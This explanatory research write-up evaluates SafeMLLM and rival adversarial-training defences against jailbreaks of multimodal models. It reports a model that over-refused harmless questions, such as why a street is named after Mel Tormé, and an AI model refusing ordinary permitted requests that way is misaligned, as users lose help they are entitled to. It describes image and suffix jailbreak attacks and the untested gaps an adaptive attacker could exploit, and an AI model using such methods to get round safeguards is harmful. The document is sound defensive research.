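The low scores come from over-refusal. When asked why a street might be named after the singer Mel Tormé, a model trained without the utility loss replied that naming streets after people involved in harmful activities is unethical. It also declined to say whether someone in a picture was walking or standing on skis. GPT-4-Turbo gave these replies 1 and 2 points, so the test detects this kind of failure. LLaVA-13B again barely changed, which suggests that it could learn to resist the attacks without losing its ability to recognize harmless questions.

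This is a fairly easy test for SafeMLLM because the questions come from the same collection as the harmless training examples. MM-Vet is a more independent test. Its 217 questions about pictures cover recognition, text reading, knowledge, language generation, spatial awareness and mathematics, and GPT-4-Turbo again grades the answers.

| Model | Total, original | Total, SafeMLLM | Text reading, original | Text reading, SafeMLLM |
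|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-7B | 32.2 | 32.5 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| LLaVA-13B | 36.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 27.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29.8 | 29.1 | 22.6 | 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 27.8 | 31.3 | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 21.8 | 22.2 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 20.8 | 22.8 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

With SafeMLLM, the total score rose at least slightly in five models and fell by 0.7 points in InstructBLIP-7B. R2D2 lowered the score in all six models, and CAT lowered it in five. VLGuard lowered it by about two points in LLaVA-7B and about three in LLaVA-13B.

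Learning to refuse is unlikely to make a model better at answering questions, so the rises probably have another cause. They may come from SafeMLLM's utility loss, which trains the model on detailed answers written by GPT-4. R2D2 and CAT do not use these answers. InstructBLIP-13B gained most in language generation (from 10.4 to 26.1) and knowledge (from 16.0 to 25.4), where practice at writing fuller answers would help. Training a model on the utility loss alone would separate the two effects.

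Despite the gains, SafeMLLM made both models worse at reading text. InstructBLIP-7B lost about two-fifths of its text-reading score, and MiniGPT-4-13B lost about a third. R2D2 and CAT also lowered both models' scores, but they lowered InstructBLIP-7B's less than SafeMLLM did. This loss would matter more than the total score to someone who uses a model mainly to read signs or documents.

FigStep attacks put the harmful question in the picture as text, so a model that is bad at reading text in images would also be harder to attack this way. This could explain part of the protection on InstructBLIP-7B, but not the protection on LLaVA, which kept its reading scores and still stopped every FigStep attack. In one published example from MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-13B declined to help with buying stolen personal information. That subject appeared only in the picture, so the model had evidently read it.

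Neither utility test includes harmless questions that sound harmful, the kind that Zong and colleagues found LLaVA refused more often after VLGuard training. SafeMLLM's harmless training examples are ordinary questions about pictures, which give the model little practice at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that use similar words. How often the trained model refuses such harmless requests is unknown.

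Every harmless question in both utility tests comes with an image, as did the harmless training examples. Because the harmful training examples had no images, a model could have learned to refuse any text-only question. Yin and colleagues left the image out of their published GCG and AutoDAN examples to save computation, so a model that refused all text-only questions would have stopped those attacks and still done well on both utility tests. Such a rule probably isn't the full explanation, because SafeMLLM also refused harmful questions that came with images. Testing it on harmless text-only questions would be an easy way to check how much of its protection against GCG and AutoDAN comes from recognising harm.

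## Does training on perturbed embeddings protect against real attacks?

Training with SafeMLLM uses no adversarial images and no real attack strings. The model learns to refuse harmful questions that have optimised vectors around them, and Yin and colleagues then test it on pictures and text. They don't fully set out why resistance to the vectors should carry over to real attacks, but the design seems to rest on three premises:

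1. Every attack, whether a picture or a piece of text, reaches the language model as a sequence of embeddings.
2. A few embeddings that an attacker can optimise freely are at least as powerful as an image or a suffix.
3. A model that refuses under the more powerful attack will also refuse under the weaker ones.

SafeMLLM places perturbed vectors around the question to imitate an adversarial image. This assumes that image vectors enter the same sequence as the text, which the adapters ensure in all six models tested but which isn't true of every MLLM. OpenFlamingo, for example, passes image information to the language model through cross-attention, a set of extra connections inside the network. An adversarial image there bypasses the input sequence, so vectors placed around the question would not imitate it.

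The argument also doesn't cover attacks such as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which hide the request by putting the harmful content in the picture. In SafeMLLM's training, the harmful question is always typed, and stronger vectors around a typed question would not teach a model to recognise a question in a picture. SafeMLLM still stopped every FigStep attack and all but one of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, so its refusals must generalise in some way that the three premises don't explain.

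### What eight free vectors can stand in for

The case for training against a more powerful attacker is easy to write down. Let *E* be the set of vector sequences available to the attacker in training, and *I* the set that real images can produce. If *E* contains everything in *I*, the best attack in *E* is at least as good as the best image:

$$I\subseteq E\;\Longrightarrow\;\max_{v\in I}\log p_{\theta}(c\mid v,x)\;\le\;\max_{v\in E}\log p_{\theta}(c\mid v,x)$$

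Here *x* is the harmful question, *c* is the affirmative response, and *θ* is the model's weights. A defender who keeps the right-hand side low protects the model against every image without having to train on images.

SafeMLLM's vectors don't meet this condition. In LLaVA-7B, the eight vectors before the question contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, and the attacker can change each of them directly. An image attacker can change 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 pixel values, about ten times as many, but controls the vectors only indirectly. The encoder and adapter turn the pixels into 576 vectors, or about 2.4 million numbers, and most combinations of 576 vectors don't correspond to any picture.

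Free vectors can take values that no picture would produce, but an image fills far more positions. The language model computes its answer from weighted averages over all the earlier positions, so an image can work through hundreds of small contributions, while each of the eight vectors has to contribute a lot. Only experiments can show which attack is stronger, and the answer may differ between models.

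The CoE-Attack starts from random words and takes 40 gradient steps, so it may not find the strongest attack possible with eight vectors. A model can resist the attack it finds and still fail against one found by a longer search. Forty small steps may also leave the vectors fairly close to ordinary word embeddings, while an image's vectors don't have to be close to them.

Training with 576 free vectors would meet the condition for LLaVA, since the attacker's options would then include every image. But this would lose much of the computational saving and might not improve protection. On MiniGPT-4-13B, raising the number of vectors to 64 weakened protection, so training against a stronger attacker does not always produce a more robust model.

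### Evidence that robustness carries over

The experiments still give some reason to think that perturbed embeddings can replace real images in training. The best evidence comes from InstructBLIP-13B, which resisted the ImgJP image attack much better when training included the vectors before the question. Optimising those vectors evidently helped the model resist real images.

LLaVA-13B is much less informative because it hardly needed adversarial training. Training it on real adversarial images worked as well as training it on vectors, but this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent.

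Robustness can also carry over from continuous vectors to text, as CAT showed on text models. In Yin and colleagues' multimodal tests, GCG succeeded 10% of the time on average against CAT and 23% against R2D2, even though R2D2 trains on GCG strings and CAT doesn't. CAT did better on four of the six models, and R2D2 did better on the two MiniGPT-4 models.

Fu and Wang's theory offers a partial explanation. They analyse a linear transformer, a simplified network that is easier to study mathematically, on a task where the prompt contains pairs of numbers and the network must predict the value for a new input. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker tampers with the prompt, and this bound falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. This fits the idea that training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacks that use real tokens.

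An earlier result concerns the length of the attack. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used a similar simplified model and let the attacker add a number of perturbed examples to the prompt. Their bound depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of perturbed examples in training and in the later attack. To keep the ratio constant against an attack four times as long, the defender only has to double the length used in training. They also trained real language models against suffixes of different lengths, and attack success rose with the same ratio.

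This is encouraging for a method that trains on eight vectors. GCG's 32-token suffix gives a ratio of √32/8, or about 0.7. If the formula also applied to images, the ratio would be 1 for MiniGPT-4-7B, which uses 64 image vectors, and 3 for LLaVA, which uses 576, so LLaVA would be the hardest model to protect. After SafeMLLM training, ImgJP did succeed most often on LLaVA-7B, with six successes, but it had none on LLaVA-13B.

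These calculations are only suggestive. Both theories concern text models without a vision encoder. The proofs cover a simplified network that predicts numbers, so we can't infer from them how often a chat model will refuse, and the ratio gives no threshold below which a model is safe.

### Adversarial training that made LLaVA worse

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) provide the clearest contrary evidence in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on adversarial images, updating the adapter and the language model, as SafeMLLM does, while keeping the vision encoder fixed. In each round, a simulated attacker took three gradient steps to make the correct answer unlikely, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The model then learned to give the correct answer for the altered image.

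The table compares this training on LLaVA's standard encoder, CLIP, with the same training on an encoder already trained at very large scale on adversarial images paired with text. Captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Question scores are percentages of correct answers. The attack columns use the strongest attack in the study, which can change each pixel value by up to 8.

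| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Standard encoder, adversarial training | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Robust encoder, adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With the standard encoder, adversarial training nearly halved the captioning score on clean images and gave no protection. The model already had almost no robustness to the strongest attack, and its captioning score under a weaker attack fell from 5.1 to 1.8. With the robust encoder, the same training helped a little, but most of the robustness was already there. Malik and colleagues conclude that robust visual features are a prerequisite for adversarial training of an MLLM. At first sight, this counts against SafeMLLM, which starts from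 ordinary encoders and leaves them unchanged.

But the two methods train for different tasks. The language model needs accurate information about a picture to caption it correctly, and if an attack corrupts that information in the encoder, later parts of the network may be unable to recover it. The model could correctly refuse a typed harmful question while ignoring the picture, because it only needs to understand the question, which the image attack leaves intact.

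The perturbations and training losses differ too. Malik and colleagues change pixels and pass the images through the encoder, while SafeMLLM optimises vectors after the adapter, so the adapter is never exposed to an attack. The adversarial loss used by Malik and colleagues includes only perturbed images. SafeMLLM pairs its defense loss with ordinary questions about clean images, which probably helps it avoid the collapse in clean performance.

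Malik and colleagues ran a jailbreak test that paired images from the VAA attack with about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16, LLaVA with the standard encoder gave 573 toxic answers. The robust encoder reduced this to 217, and adversarial training to 196, without any training on refusals. With changes of up to 128, the numbers were 541, 271 and 261. The test left out the adversarially trained model with the standard encoder, which limits the comparison with SafeMLLM. We therefore can't tell whether the training that ruined that model's captions would also have made it easier to jailbreak.

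The results suggest that SafeMLLM and robust encoders solve different parts of the problem. SafeMLLM trains the language model to refuse, but there is no reason to expect this to make its descriptions of adversarial pictures reliable. In another test by Malik and colleagues, attackers almost always got LLaVA with the standard encoder to produce the specific false caption they wanted. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only jailbreaks and leave other security threats to future work. Training SafeMLLM on top of a robust encoder would be an obvious experiment.

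### Training on real images and suffixes

ProEAT trains on actual adversarial images and text. Lu, Pang and colleagues introduced it in March 2025 in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* and renamed it E2AT in a January 2026 revision. They call it the first adversarial training method for defending MLLMs against jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues make much the same claim for SafeMLLM, whose preprint appeared a month earlier.

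ProEAT first trains the adapter. A simulated attacker changes an image to move the adapter's output as far as possible from its output for the original image, and training then brings the two outputs closer together. This directly trains a part of the network that SafeMLLM's defense loss doesn't update.

The next stage trains the adapter and the language model together. It pairs 520 harmful questions with ordinary photographs, alters the photographs to encourage a harmful answer, and runs GCG for 20 iterations to produce text suffixes. The model learns to refuse these inputs while continuing to answer normal ones. To keep the computation manageable, ProEAT limits the GCG search to these few iterations and produces the image and the suffix one after the other.

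Lu and colleagues also adjust the balance between refusing and answering during training. They keep moving averages of the loss on harmful inputs and the loss on normal inputs, then weight each loss by its share of the total. If the model does badly on normal questions, those questions get more weight. SafeMLLM weights its defense and utility losses equally throughout.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ProEAT reduced the average attack success rate from 45.2% to 5.4%. Lu and colleagues call this a weighted rate, but it equals the plain average over five kinds of attack from JailBreakV-28K, a collection of ready-made jailbreaks:

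| Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B | No defense | VLGuard | ProEAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic | 64% | 5% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Template | 69% | 50% | 8% |
| FigStep | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| Query-relevant images | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 45.2% | 11.2% | 5.4% |

The full version of ProEAT is weak against FigStep, an attack that writes harmful questions in pictures. FigStep still succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 4% against a version of ProEAT that trained only the adapter. Adding real text attacks to the training apparently didn't help against it. The full method was better against query-relevant images, where the success rate fell from 16% to zero. Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary questions about images, rose slightly from 54.5% to 57.7%.

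These figures don't show whether ProEAT is a better defense than SafeMLLM. Lu and colleagues compared their method with four other defenses, including VLGuard, but not with SafeMLLM in these tests. They also used different questions and a different judge. Most importantly, they assume a black-box attacker, whereas Yin and colleagues tested their models against a more capable one. ProEAT's training attacks do look more like real white-box attacks than SafeMLLM's. Running ImgJP and GCG from scratch on ProEAT's weights would give a much better comparison.

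Another option is to restrict what an image can pass to the language model. *Q-MLLM* (2025) replaces continuous image features with entries from a fixed set of codes. Small changes to the pixels then often have no effect, and because the answer no longer varies smoothly with the pixels, attackers can't optimise images as efficiently. This method changes the model's architecture, whereas SafeMLLM can start from an existing model.

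### What the tests left out

Yin and colleagues ran their white-box attacks on the defended weights, which is a stricter test than many defenses face. But they used existing attacks with their usual objectives. All of these except VAA optimize for an affirmative opening to the response, which SafeMLLM trains the model to avoid. VAA also failed almost every time, but it was the weakest of the four white-box attacks on the original models.

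An attacker who knew how SafeMLLM works could choose an objective that its training doesn't cover. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defenses by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. SafeMLLM was not one of the twelve, but the result is a good reason not to assume that its near-zero attack success rates would hold against a determined attacker.

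The argument for SafeMLLM depends on the assumption that the trained model resists freely optimised vectors. A useful test would be to run the existing CoE-Attack on the finished model with new questions, more steps and several starting points. Yin and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for such a test. If longer searches succeeded easily, the low success rates of image and text attacks would need another explanation.

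The SafeMLLM paper also didn't test an attack that optimises an image and a suffix together. SafeMLLM should have some advantage against such an attack because it trains with vectors on both sides of the question. It is unknown whether training with eight vectors on each side prepares the model well enough for 576 image vectors plus a long suffix.

Someone who holds the weights can also change them, and Yin and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning would remove the refusals. An attacker wouldn't need to fine-tune the released LLaVA-7B version, because the protection is a separate download that anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out.

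SafeMLLM is therefore most useful when someone other than the attacker runs the model. For example, a company might offer a service built on the public protected weights. An attacker could download the same weights and use them to optimise an image, so white-box robustness matters. But the attacker could send only pictures and text to the company's model, and couldn't insert vectors directly.

Yin and colleagues also note that their method may not work against attacks through audio or video. Many models turn these inputs into embeddings, so the same training could in principle cover them too. Video would be a harder test of the eight-vector substitute, because a model that processed each frame the way LLaVA processes a picture would receive 576 vectors per frame.
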